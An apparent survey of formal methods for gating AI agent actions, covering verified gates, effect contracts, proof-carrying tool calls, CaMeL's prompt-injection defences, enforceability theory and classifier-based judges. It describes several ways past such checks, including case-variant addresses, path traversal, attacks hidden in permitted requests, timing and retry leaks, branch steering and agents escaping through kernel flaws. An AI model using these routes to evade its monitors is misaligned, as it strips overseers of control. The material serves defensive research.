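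The result still depends on what "X" means. Suppose X is `drop@evil.example` and the program compares addresses as plain text. The model can save `drop@EVIL.example`, which passes the comparison. Domain names are not case-sensitive, so the email arrives in the forbidden mailbox. The proof is still correct, but the program's author wrongly assumed that addresses with different text belong to different mailboxes.

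### The soundness theorem

In the general version, each step starts in a state *s*, where the AI chooses an action *a*. The system then emits an event *e* at its boundary and moves to a new state *s′*. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that every step must satisfy. It has one version for the abstract model (Π_M) and one for the concrete system (Π_I).

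The theorem has two assumptions:

- **A1, safety of the abstract model.** For every sequence of actions, every step of the abstract model satisfies Π_M.
- **A2, refinement.** The starting states of the two systems correspond. From any pair of corresponding states, each concrete step has a matching abstract step with the same action, a matching event and a corresponding new state. If the abstract step satisfies Π_M, the concrete step satisfies Π_I.

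Under A1 and A2, every step of the concrete system satisfies Π_I, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof takes an arbitrary run of the concrete system and matches its steps one at a time to build a run of the abstract model with the same actions. A1 applies to every sequence of actions, so each abstract step is safe. By the last part of A2, each concrete step is therefore safe too.

So far, the conclusion covers only events in the model. To extend it to the outside world, Moon and Varshney add an assumption they call *effect exclusivity*, that every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed action interface and appears as a modelled event. This assumption is equivalent to complete mediation. Dafny cannot check it, because an effect that bypasses the interface is not in the program Dafny analyses.

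A deployed system can therefore fail in three ways. The refinement proof may fail, which Dafny reports. An effect may also bypass the interface, or the policy may not express what its author wanted, and Dafny reports neither of these.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of steps, and a loop moves from one step to the next according to the action the current step emits. They verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action and a policy with three rules:

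- The agent reads only files under a configured workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

Even rules this simple have to be written carefully. The final theorem expresses the folder rule as a test, `StartsWith`, on the file's path and the workspace folder. If this test compares plain text, the path `/work/../secrets` passes for the folder `/work`, even though it leads outside that folder. Some other component would then have to resolve such paths before they reach the gate.

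Writing specifications and proofs by hand takes a lot of expert labour, so Moon and Varshney had language models do it, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. This creates a risk that a model will read the program and write a specification that merely describes it, which the program would satisfy automatically. To prevent this, the step that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template, but not the program's code. Each specification then has to pass three tests:

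- **Resolution.** Dafny can parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline strips the proof of its main content. Verification must then fail, since otherwise the specification demands almost nothing.
- **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. Verification must again fail.

They ran the pipeline four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every specification passed the three tests, and Dafny completed every proof. Verifying one path through an agent took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds. Most of the computation went into generating what Dafny checked, and a whole run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens.

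In comparison runs, the model could see the code while it wrote the safety property, and this produced an empty guarantee. The document agent may read only approved documents, but the template had fields only for tool calls and approved tools. Without access to the code, the model treated each document read as a tool call, so the proof established that the agent reads only approved documents. With access, the model left the list of tool calls empty because the fields did not match. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and nothing restricted which documents the agent could read. This specification also passed all three tests. Moon and Varshney propose a further test to check that each safety rule applies to something that can happen.

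The method itself has other limits. The theorem applies to a mathematical description of the program that leaves out concurrency, timing, side channels and hardware faults. The policy refers only to actions, events and states, so it doesn't cover whether an agent is truthful or manipulative. The guarantee is also less informative when the interface allows broad actions. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", the proof can show that commands pass through the gate but very little about what they do. PocketFlow is an easy case because it has only four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on a large framework such as LangChain.

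### Contracts over observable effects

A proof about events is useful only if the gate can observe those events. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) makes this requirement explicit for agents that test websites for security flaws. Such an agent must attack its client's site without attacking anyone else's. In the paper's main example, the client permits tests only on subdomains of example.com, with at most 10,000 web requests, all of type GET or HEAD. The agent may send reports only to the operator's dashboard.

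They turn these terms into a contract. An event is admissible if its target is in scope, the contract allows and does not forbid that kind of effect, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient. It must also fit the budget for each limited resource:

cost(*e*) + total cost of earlier events ≤ *B*.

The monitor allows admissible events and blocks all others. If the agent requests a page on the client's site and the site redirects it to another company's domain, the monitor allows the first request and blocks the second. If the agent follows a malicious page's instructions to send its findings to evil.com, the monitor blocks that request too, without having to detect the prompt injection.

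The soundness theorem is that, for any finite sequence of proposed events, those the monitor lets through satisfy the contract. This holds because an empty history satisfies the contract, and the monitor adds an event only after checking it against the history so far. David and colleagues checked this core in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but unlike Moon and Varshney, they have not built the gate.

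Most of the difficulty lies in the *Effect Observability Assumption*. In the website example, the contract covers three classes of effect: network requests, file access and running programs. The assumption is that every real effect of these kinds corresponds to an event, which the monitor handles before the effect happens. A deployment must also describe each event correctly. Lean checks neither the assumption nor the descriptions.

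The right place for the monitor depends on what the contract's rules cover. A monitor in the operating system kernel, which handles all network traffic, can enforce rules about destinations, files and programs. But it cannot enforce a rule that allows only GET and HEAD web requests if the requests are encrypted, because it can't tell a GET from a POST. Browsers and other programs usually encrypt web requests with the TLS protocol before handing them to the kernel. David and colleagues therefore require the monitor to act where the request is still readable, for example in a tool wrapper or a web proxy.

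Even at the right layer, the monitor can check only what the event includes. In David and colleagues' example, it blocks a POST request that carries a database attack, but only because the contract does not allow POST. Their network event records the destination, port, protocol, request type and size, but not the rest of the web address. The agent could put a similar attack in the address of a GET request to the client's site, and the contract would allow it. They say the guarantee does not cover hidden messages in permitted traffic, signals in the timing of requests, or mistakes in the contract.

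### A proof for every call

In both of these designs, somebody has to write a rule that permits only safe actions. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Ciliberto and colleagues, the parties instead state what must remain true, such as "spending stays within €2,000", and the agent must attach a proof to each tool call that the call preserves this condition. The Airlock, a separate component, works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent may take a long time to find a proof, but the Airlock only has to check it, so it can enforce conditions that no program could decide without being given a proof.

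The contract has a condition C, and each tool has a model D of its possible effects. D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) means that a call with input *i*, starting in state *s*, may pass through state *s′*. If the agent's view of the current state is *v*, it has to prove that, for every active state *s* that satisfies C and would give this view,

(∃*s′* D(*i*, *s*, *s′*)) and (∀*s′* D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) ⟹ C(*s′*)).

The first half requires the tool's model to cover the call. Without this requirement, a call that the model did not describe would have no possible outcomes, so "every outcome is acceptable" would be trivially true, much like the empty rule in the PocketFlow experiment. The second half requires the condition to hold throughout the call, whatever the outcome and regardless of anything the agent cannot see.

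In the travel example, the agent has committed €900 of the €2,000 budget to a hotel. It could prove that a further booking of at most €1,000 is safe, because the total cannot exceed €1,900. No such proof exists for a €1,200 booking, which would bring the total to €2,100. The agent can choose the order and size of its payments within the budget, and nobody has to set a separate limit for each one.

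Finding a proof takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. The agent therefore states how many of the Airlock's own control steps can pass before the proof becomes invalid. The proof has to cover every state those steps could produce, and the request expires if it arrives too late.

The theorem is that the contract's condition holds at every moment from start to finish, for any agent, however hostile. It assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models cover everything that can happen, that the contract starts and runs in compliant states, and that the Airlock executes its procedure correctly. Extending the guarantee to the outside world takes three more assumptions:

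- **Fidelity.** The recorded state remains a true description of the world.
- **Adequacy.** If the recorded state satisfies the contract, the world is safe in the sense the parties specified.
- **Isolation.** The agent can act only through the Airlock.

The agent can submit a valid proof and still break the budget if a hotel adds a €150 fee that the booking tool's model leaves out. The parties may also write the wrong contract. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates.

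They have checked the theory in Lean but have not measured how often agents can find the proofs in time, or what resources that takes. Without those measurements, we don't know how much useful work such an agent would get done, because the safety theorem doesn't cover that.

### CaMeL and untrusted data

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses prompt injection by controlling what untrusted data can influence. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design works. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model never reads untrusted data such as incoming emails. A separate *quarantined* model extracts information from that data but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each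 tool call.

In one of their examples, the plan reads messages from a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model has already written it, but can post a false address for Bob. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise notes that separating the two models fixes which calls run and under what conditions but does not stop untrusted data from affecting the calls' arguments.

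Untrusted data can also determine which branch of a plan runs. If the plan pays invoices marked "urgent" and holds the rest for review, whoever writes an invoice decides whether it is paid or held. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this *branch steering* and does not count it as a violation, because both branches were in the plan from the start.

The labels and policies can stop messages from going to the false email address, because a policy can refuse any address that came from an untrusted source. But it would also refuse Bob's real address if that came from the same channel, so a strict policy blocks some legitimate work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that CaMeL completes half as many tasks in the banking section of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, when its policy checks are turned on.

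Moon and Varshney mention CaMeL among efforts to apply formal verification to AI safety. But Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to theirs, and they found gaps in how it tracks information. In one example, a plan reveals whether a customer's bank balance is high. The variable `rich` starts as true, and the plan sets it to false only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, that change never runs, so CaMeL never labels `rich` as secret. The plan can then send an email if `rich` is true, and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

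A second gap is that CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary retry loop that it does not track. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker could extract the whole secret by repeating such attempts.

The first gap matters most if the privileged model, which writes the plans, is itself hostile, because text in an email cannot reach that model to make it write a leaking plan. CaMeL differs from the other three designs in that its separation protects a trustworthy planner from untrusted data. If the planner is hostile, the separation does not help, and only the policies at the tool calls remain as protection.

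Later work adds some of the missing proofs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each plan into a finite model and check it before any tool runs. This lets them enforce rules about a whole plan, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. Because their model allows loops to run any number of times, the check may reject some safe plans.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) called for a machine-checked theorem that secret data cannot influence public outputs except through authorized channels. Garby and colleagues prove such a theorem in Lean for their own small programming language, and it covers programs that a model writes at runtime. The theorem still allows an observer to learn something about secret data from whether a program finishes. In the AgentDojo banking tests, an agent built in this language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its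 policy checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that enforcement need not halve an agent's usefulness, at least on one set of banking tasks.

### Whether the proof only moves trust elsewhere

All four designs still have a trusted base.

| Design | Trusted base | Outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | The policy; the correspondence between the abstract model, the program and real effects; effect exclusivity; Dafny and its compiler; the code that passes the model's actions to the gate | Truthfulness and other properties of content; concurrency, timing, side channels and hardware faults; effects outside the interface |
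| David and colleagues | The monitor's code; the points where it intercepts effects; the description of each event; the contract; Lean and the definitions written in it | The contents of permitted messages; timing; mistakes in the contract; tools that bypass the monitor |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | The proof checker; the Airlock and its host; the tool models and the services they describe; the agent's isolation | Whether the contract says what the parties meant; whether the agent finds proofs in time; harm to people outside the contract |
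| CaMeL | The interpreter and its labels; the policies; the user's request; the privileged model, for its choice of steps | CaMeL has no soundness theorem of its own; its design also permits branch steering and does not rule out leaks through timing |

Moon and Varshney's proof removes the need to trust the code that decides which actions to allow, and it covers cases that nobody tested. The verified gate still depends on other things, most of which an unverified gate also needs. Both need the right policy, an accurate view of each action, a working operating system and no route around the gate. Verification adds the proof tools and the formal description of the system to that list.

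The first three designs also remove the model from the trusted base, along with its training, its prompts and everything it reads. This is a large gain because researchers have no reliable way to verify what a model will do. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which harmful behaviour deliberately planted in models survived safety training. The remaining components are mostly conventional software and written rules, which people can inspect. An operator can also switch to a newer model without redoing the proof.

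Moon and Varshney conclude that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. That is true of the theorem, but a more capable agent may be better at finding ways to break its assumptions. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a user gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. An agent that found such a flaw could bypass the verified interface even though the proof is correct. They therefore recommend running a verified gate inside a sandbox, so that an agent that escapes the gate still faces a second barrier.

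## Which limits a gate can enforce exactly

A proof that a gate follows its policy is useful only if a gate can enforce that kind of policy. To find out which kinds qualify, we can consider an ideal gate that receives every action before it takes effect and correctly determines every relevant fact, even a difficult one such as whether an email contains personal data. If this gate cannot enforce a policy, no real gate can.

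Exact enforcement requires both *soundness*, which means that no violation gets through, and *transparency*, which means that the gate lets every compliant sequence of actions through unchanged. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that blocks everything also blocks every violation.

### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the current run, up to the present moment, and Schneider derived three conditions from this:

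- The policy must judge each run by itself, because the monitor cannot know what the program would have done in other runs.
- A violation must be permanent. If a later step could repair it, the monitor would have to rely on that step, and the program might end first.
- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a reason to intervene.

Policies that meet these conditions are the safety properties defined earlier. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program first reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if it tries to send a message. The email assistant's rule against sending anything after the user revokes access works the same way.

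Some familiar security policies don't meet the conditions. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret were different, which a monitor can't determine from a single run. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after reading the secret file, but this also blocks harmless messages. The policies "nobody has to wait forever" and "eventually reply to every customer" also fail.

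A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. The rule "nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is broken at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. A gate with a reliable clock can still enforce "no transfers after 5 p.m.", because it only has to block transfers.

Schneider also showed that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so a developer can write a separate check for each of the assistant's rules.

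### Holding actions back

Schneider's monitor can only allow a step or stop the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can also suppress individual actions and insert actions on the program's behalf. By combining these, it can hold an action back and release it later.

The policy "every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation may still arrive. An edit automaton can still enforce it. When the program requests a payment, the automaton holds it back until the program requests the confirmation, then releases both in order. If the program never requests the confirmation, the automaton never releases the payment.

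Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for a large class of policies, which they call *infinite renewal properties*. Under such a policy, an endless sequence of actions complies exactly when it keeps returning to a compliant state. The payment policy belongs to the class because a compliant sequence keeps reaching points where every payment so far has its confirmation. The class contains all safety properties and some *liveness properties*, which are policies that any unfinished sequence could still satisfy.

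The extra power depends on being able to delay an action without affecting what happens next. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) repeats a warning from Ligatti and colleagues that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, let the program receive a reply, and only then decide whether to send the email. Payments can have the same problem. If the assistant waits for the bank's receipt before it confirms a payment, and the monitor waits for that confirmation before it releases the payment, the payment is never released.

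Khoury and Hallé therefore sort actions by what a monitor can do to them. For example, a monitor can block an email but can't send one that the program never requested, and it can add a delay but can't remove one that the program causes. It can hold back an action and release it later only if it can both block and insert that action, so the class that Ligatti and colleagues found is an upper limit, and a real monitor may enforce much less.

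### Gates before irreversible tool calls

Ray asks what remains when the gate cannot hold anything back. For each tool call, the gate decides immediately, and an allowed action is irreversible. Ray's theorem applies to any policy that permits at least one sequence of actions. A gate can enforce such a policy exactly if and only if

- the policy is a safety property, and
- a program can decide, for any finite sequence of effects, whether it already contains a violation.

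These conditions are sufficient because the gate, like David and colleagues' monitor, can check a proposed action together with the effects so far and block the action if the combination would contain a violation.

Ray proves by contradiction that the policy must be a safety property. If it is not, some infinite sequence of actions *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, … violates the policy, although every finite beginning of the sequence could still continue in a compliant way. Suppose an agent proposes these actions one at a time. The gate has to allow *x*₁, because some compliant sequence starts with *x*₁ and a transparent gate lets all of that sequence through. It has to allow *x*₂ after *x*₁ for the same reason, and so on for every later action. The gate therefore lets the whole violating sequence through, so it is not sound.

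Ray's counterexample is the policy "every payment is eventually confirmed". When the assistant requests a payment, a transparent gate has to allow it, because a confirmation may follow. If none follows, the gate has let through a violation and cannot get the money back. Ray shows that letting the gate decide at random or substitute another action doesn't help.

A developer who needs this kind of protection can change the policy to a safety property, such as "no payment without an earlier confirmation" or "after a payment, allow nothing except its confirmation". The second policy limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment. Schneider gives a similar rule, in which a seller may do nothing except deliver the service once a customer has paid. The rule cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop acting.

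Unlike Schneider's result, Ray's theorem has no exception for clocks, because it covers only sequences of actions that the gate can block. It also assumes that the ideal gate judges correctly, and Ray has separate results for gates that make mistakes.

### The payment cap

The assistant's cap on transfers shows exact enforcement at work. Suppose it may send each recipient at most €1,000 a day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and each day, and allows a transfer of *v* only if

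*total so far* + *v* ≤ 1,000.

These are four requests to pay the same recipient on one day:

| Request | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400 | €0 | €400 | Allow |
| €350 | €400 | €750 | Allow |
| €300 | €750 | €1,050 | Refuse |
| €250 | €750 | €1,000 | Allow |

The refused transfer adds nothing to the total, so the last request still fits within the limit. The gate refuses exactly the transfers that would break the rule.

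The date has to come from a trusted clock. If the assistant could supply the date, a false one would start a new total and allow another €1,000.

A rule that a gate enforces exactly can still be a poor one. An attacker who controls ten accounts can have the assistant send €1,000 to each, for a total of €10,000. The attacker can also have it send €1,000 to one account just before midnight and another €1,000 just after. Both attacks comply with the rule, because it limits the daily amount per recipient, while the user cares about the total loss.

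A second counter that totals all transfers would stop the split among ten accounts. With a total cap of €2,000 a day, the gate would refuse the third transfer of €1,000. But it would also refuse some legitimate payments on a day when the rent and a large repair bill are both due, and Ray's theorem doesn't help to choose the cap.

### Checking a set of rules for mistakes

Before deployment, a developer might want a tool that checks whether a set of rules can ever refuse anything. If the rules can't, they probably contain a mistake, such as a condition that never holds.

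Ray proves that no such tool can work for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, and Ray constructs a set of rules that refuses something exactly when the imitated program stops. A tool that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can answer in every case.

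The problem becomes solvable if counters only go up and the rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers. For the payment cap, the tool would need to check only totals from €0 to €1,000 and one more value, "more than €1,000", because a total above the cap can never fall back below it. Checking one recipient would be enough, because each recipient's total is independent of the others. Ray shows that the memory needed for such a check grows only moderately with the size of the rules (the problem is in the class PSPACE), although the check may still take a long time.

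Rules of this restricted kind include payment caps, quotas, "log in before reading" and "no sending after access is revoked". A rule that lowers the total when a recipient returns money is not of this kind, because its counter can go down.

A gate can still enforce more complicated rules, because it only has to update its counters and check one action at a time. The developer loses only the assurance that a tool can always find mistakes in the rules beforehand.

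### Rice's theorem

McCann argues that a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 rules out a whole approach to governing AI systems. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Having effects that comply with a policy is one of these properties, unless the policy allows everything or nothing.

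The argument is correct for a tool that reads an arbitrary program and must decide in advance whether it will ever break the policy. McCann extends the argument to monitoring, stating that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. This is true only if the monitor has to predict the action, because the program might compute for years before it acts, or never act. A gate does not need to predict the action because it checks each request when it arrives, comparing one finite request against a finite history.

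McCann's own proposal depends on this difference. Programs may compute anything, but they can affect the world only by submitting a structured description of the proposed effect. The gate checks the description instead of the program, and McCann agrees that Rice's theorem does not apply to that check. McCann also accepts that analysing whole programs can become decidable if the developer restricts the language they are written in.

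Filters that judge one output at a time also avoid Rice's theorem, as McCann acknowledges, but they still have no exact test for a vague term such as "harmful".

Rice's theorem applies again when a tool accepts code. A request to a tool called `run_code` is a finite piece of text, but its effects depend on what the code does. The theorem limits a gate that has to approve the code by reading it, but not one that checks each network request the code makes while it runs.

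### The theorem on finite rulebooks

A newer paper, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), shows more precisely what goes wrong when a gatekeeper judges programs in advance. In its hypothetical setup, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Each verdict needs a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

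Pérez-Acle considers three rules for programs. The first is that a program must never perform one forbidden operation, which the paper calls opening the safe. The second is that its published report must be the same whichever of two secrets it receives. The third is that it must eventually answer every request. Pérez-Acle proves that, for each rule, no pair of rulebooks can correctly cover all programs.

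Every program that opens the safe has a certificate to prove it, but some programs that never open it have no certificate. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate, since anyone can run the program that far and check. But a program might first try to solve a puzzle and open the safe only if it succeeds. The safe then stays shut exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If every program that never opens the safe had a certificate, we could use the certificates to settle every such puzzle, including the halting problem, which no program can solve.

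One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote. In tests of up to a million steps, it did not open the safe.

Adding more rules still leaves some safe programs uncertified. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be false. So no certificate exists, the search never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates. A larger rulebook that covers this program would miss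 another one built the same way.

A gate on the safe avoids this difficulty because it can let the Goldbach program run indefinitely and refuse the forbidden operation if the program ever attempts it. The gate can therefore enforce the rule easily, even though no method can certify in advance every program that obeys it. For the other two rules, checking each action is not enough either, for the reasons Schneider gave.

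| Rule | Judging the program in advance | Checking each action as it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Every violation has a certificate, but some safe programs have none | Exact enforcement is possible |
| Publish the same report whichever secret the program receives | Some compliant programs and some violations have no certificate | The gate observes only one run, so it can enforce only a stricter rule |
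| Eventually answer every request | Some compliant programs and some violations have no certificate | No moment ever comes at which the gate could refuse a violation |

### Time budgets and restricted interfaces

Real systems usually limit how long a program may run. If a program gets at most *T* steps, a gatekeeper can decide whether it opens the safe by running it for *T* steps in a sandbox. All three of Pérez-Acle's rules become decidable when they cover only the first *T* steps and, for the third rule, a fixed number of requests.

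The difficulty then becomes how long the check takes. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must use roughly the whole time budget on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and, if the checker finishes early enough, does the opposite of what it predicted. In the worst case, then, reading the code is no faster than running it. The finite memory of real computers does not help much either, because a program with *m* bits of memory can be in 2^*m* different states, and an always-correct checker may need about that many steps.

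Pérez-Acle tried this construction on eight checkers, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full budget was always right about the program built to defeat it. The other seven, including one that used half the budget, were wrong every time.

Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the set. A 128-step test caught all the unsafe programs, whatever their length. But random programs are a poor model of code from an agent that is trying to get past the check or following an attacker's instructions, and for such code the worst case matters more.

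A gatekeeper can also work without judging every program. Pérez-Acle shows that a checkable list is enough if it contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse, even if the list leaves out other safe programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system kernel, takes this approach and admits only the programs it can prove safe. A system can also require each program to come with its own proof, as Ciliberto and colleagues do for single tool calls.

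The simplest list for the safe admits only programs that contain no instruction to open it. This means it also rejects harmless programs that contain the instruction but never reach it. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens by checking every possible machine of a simple type. The list admitted 71.9% of the harmless machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

An agent whose only tools are `send_email` and `transfer` is restricted in a similar way. It can submit only a recipient with some text or an amount, not a program. The gate can then decide exactly whether a call obeys a rule such as the payment cap, but the agent loses whatever it could have done with a general programming language.

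### How many real rules qualify

How much of this matters in practice depends on the rules people want to enforce. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined rules from three AI agent benchmarks and judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of them.

The sample was small because few benchmarks state rules precisely. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 gave the agent no such rules, and 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five stated checkable rules for everything the agent does, and all five tested agents with a narrow job. Four were about customer service, so the researchers chose the most widely used of them, τ²-Bench, and added CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars. For a third field, they used MedAgentBench, which tests assistants for medical records, and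 had language models write a safety policy because it had none.

After excluding statements that were not rules for the agent, the researchers classified 42 of 51 rules in τ²-Bench as enforceable, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench, for a total of 93 of 126 (74%). This total depends a good deal on the MedAgentBench rules, which language models wrote and no hospital has adopted. Without them, it would be 59 of 69 (86%).

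Simple measures were enough to enforce 88 of the 93 enforceable rules, most often a check on the arguments of a tool call. For example, before the software cancels a ticket, it can check that the ticket belongs to the user who asked. The other five rules, all in MedAgentBench, needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking the order of calls or the flow of information.

Hong and colleagues made these classifications by hand, but one of them also implemented a check for each enforceable rule and tested it on the benchmark's data. They regard 74% as a lower bound, since other techniques might enforce more. That bound applies only to rules like these. It is little evidence about general-purpose agents, because none of the 55 benchmarks for such agents included checkable rules that applied across tasks.

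When the enforceable rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the setting. With the checks in place, agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refused call gives the agent clear feedback, so it can try a permitted alternative.

The remaining rules fell into four groups:

- **Style.** A medical assistant must remain neutral, for instance.
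- **No invented information.** The agent may state only what the user or a tool has provided.
- **Procedures.** When booking a flight, the agent must ask for the user's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

Most of these rules are safety properties. If an agent invents a fact or offers compensation too early, the violation happens at a definite moment. The ideal gate could stop it, but real code can't because it has no reliable test for an invented fact or an explicit request. For the rules in this sample, the main obstacle was judging the facts rather than Schneider's limit.

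Developers can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that code can decide it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A gate can enforce that perfectly, but it will also keep the tools blocked when a customer writes "I'd like my money back".

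## Limits that depend on fallible judgement

The email assistant is not allowed to send personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. A gate can check the recipient exactly, because an address is either on the list or not. The body is harder to check. A nine-digit number may be an identity number or an invoice number, and "the tenant in 4B who just left hospital" identifies a person without naming anyone. No ordinary program can settle such cases reliably, so the gate has to rely on a *judge*, usually a language model or a trained classifier. The judge scores each email for how likely it is to break the rule, and the gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold.

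Even if the agent cannot bypass it, such a gate enforces a limit only partially, because the judge may score a violation too low. The gate's *miss rate* is the share of violating actions that it allows, and its *false-block rate* is the share of permitted actions that it refuses. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 emails, of which 20 break the rule, and the gate has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 2%. It stops 18 violations and lets two through, but it also stops about 200 harmless emails. Because violations are rare, most of the emails it stops are harmless.

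### The trade-off between the two errors

A developer can reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but this also blocks more permitted emails. The table shows an invented judge whose scores fall into four bands. The last two columns give the error rates if the gate blocks a row's band and every higher-scoring band.

| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of permitted emails | Miss rate | False-block rate |
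|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76–100 | 60% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 51–75 | 25% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 26–50 | 10% | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| 0–25 | 5% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Blocking the highest bands first is the best policy possible with this judge. Suppose someone changes the gate that blocks the top two bands so that it lets through a sixth of the top band. The gate then catches 10 percentage points fewer of the violating emails and lets through less than one point more of the permitted ones. To make up those 10 points, it would have to block the whole third band, which contains 25% of the permitted emails. The miss rate would again be 15%, but the false-block rate would have risen from 15% to about 39%.

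The general result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Ray applies it to gates. For any maximum miss rate, the gate with the fewest false blocks ranks actions by the ratio

*P*(score | violation) / *P*(score | no violation)

and blocks those with the highest ratios. At the cut-off itself it may have to block at random. To get a miss rate of exactly 10%, for example, the gate in the table would block half the emails in the third band, for a false-block rate of 27.5%. No other rule that uses the same scores can do better. Each further reduction in misses also costs at least as much as the one before. In the table, the first 25 points cost 10 points of false blocks, the next 10 points cost 25, and the last 5 points cost 60.

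More information can give a judge a better trade-off, but only if the judge uses it well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides which actions a coding agent may take without asking the user. The classifier did worse on dangerous actions when its engineers gave it the agent's messages and the results of earlier tool calls, so they removed both.

The same classifier shows the trade-off in a deployed product. Its first stage, a quick yes-or-no check instructed to err towards blocking, blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. With both stages, the false-block rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%.

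The set of dangerous actions had only 52 cases, so the 17% figure is rough. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate, particularly because the classifier did not check some file edits.

### What conformal calibration certifies

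A developer who wants a gate to miss at most 5% of violations can use *conformal calibration* to find a suitable score threshold. The method requires no assumptions about what the scores mean, which is useful because a score of 80 out of 100 does not mean an 80% chance of a violation. Ray uses a version from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022).

The developer collects *n* known violations, has the judge score them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ rounded down. With 99 examples and a target of 5%, *k* is 5.

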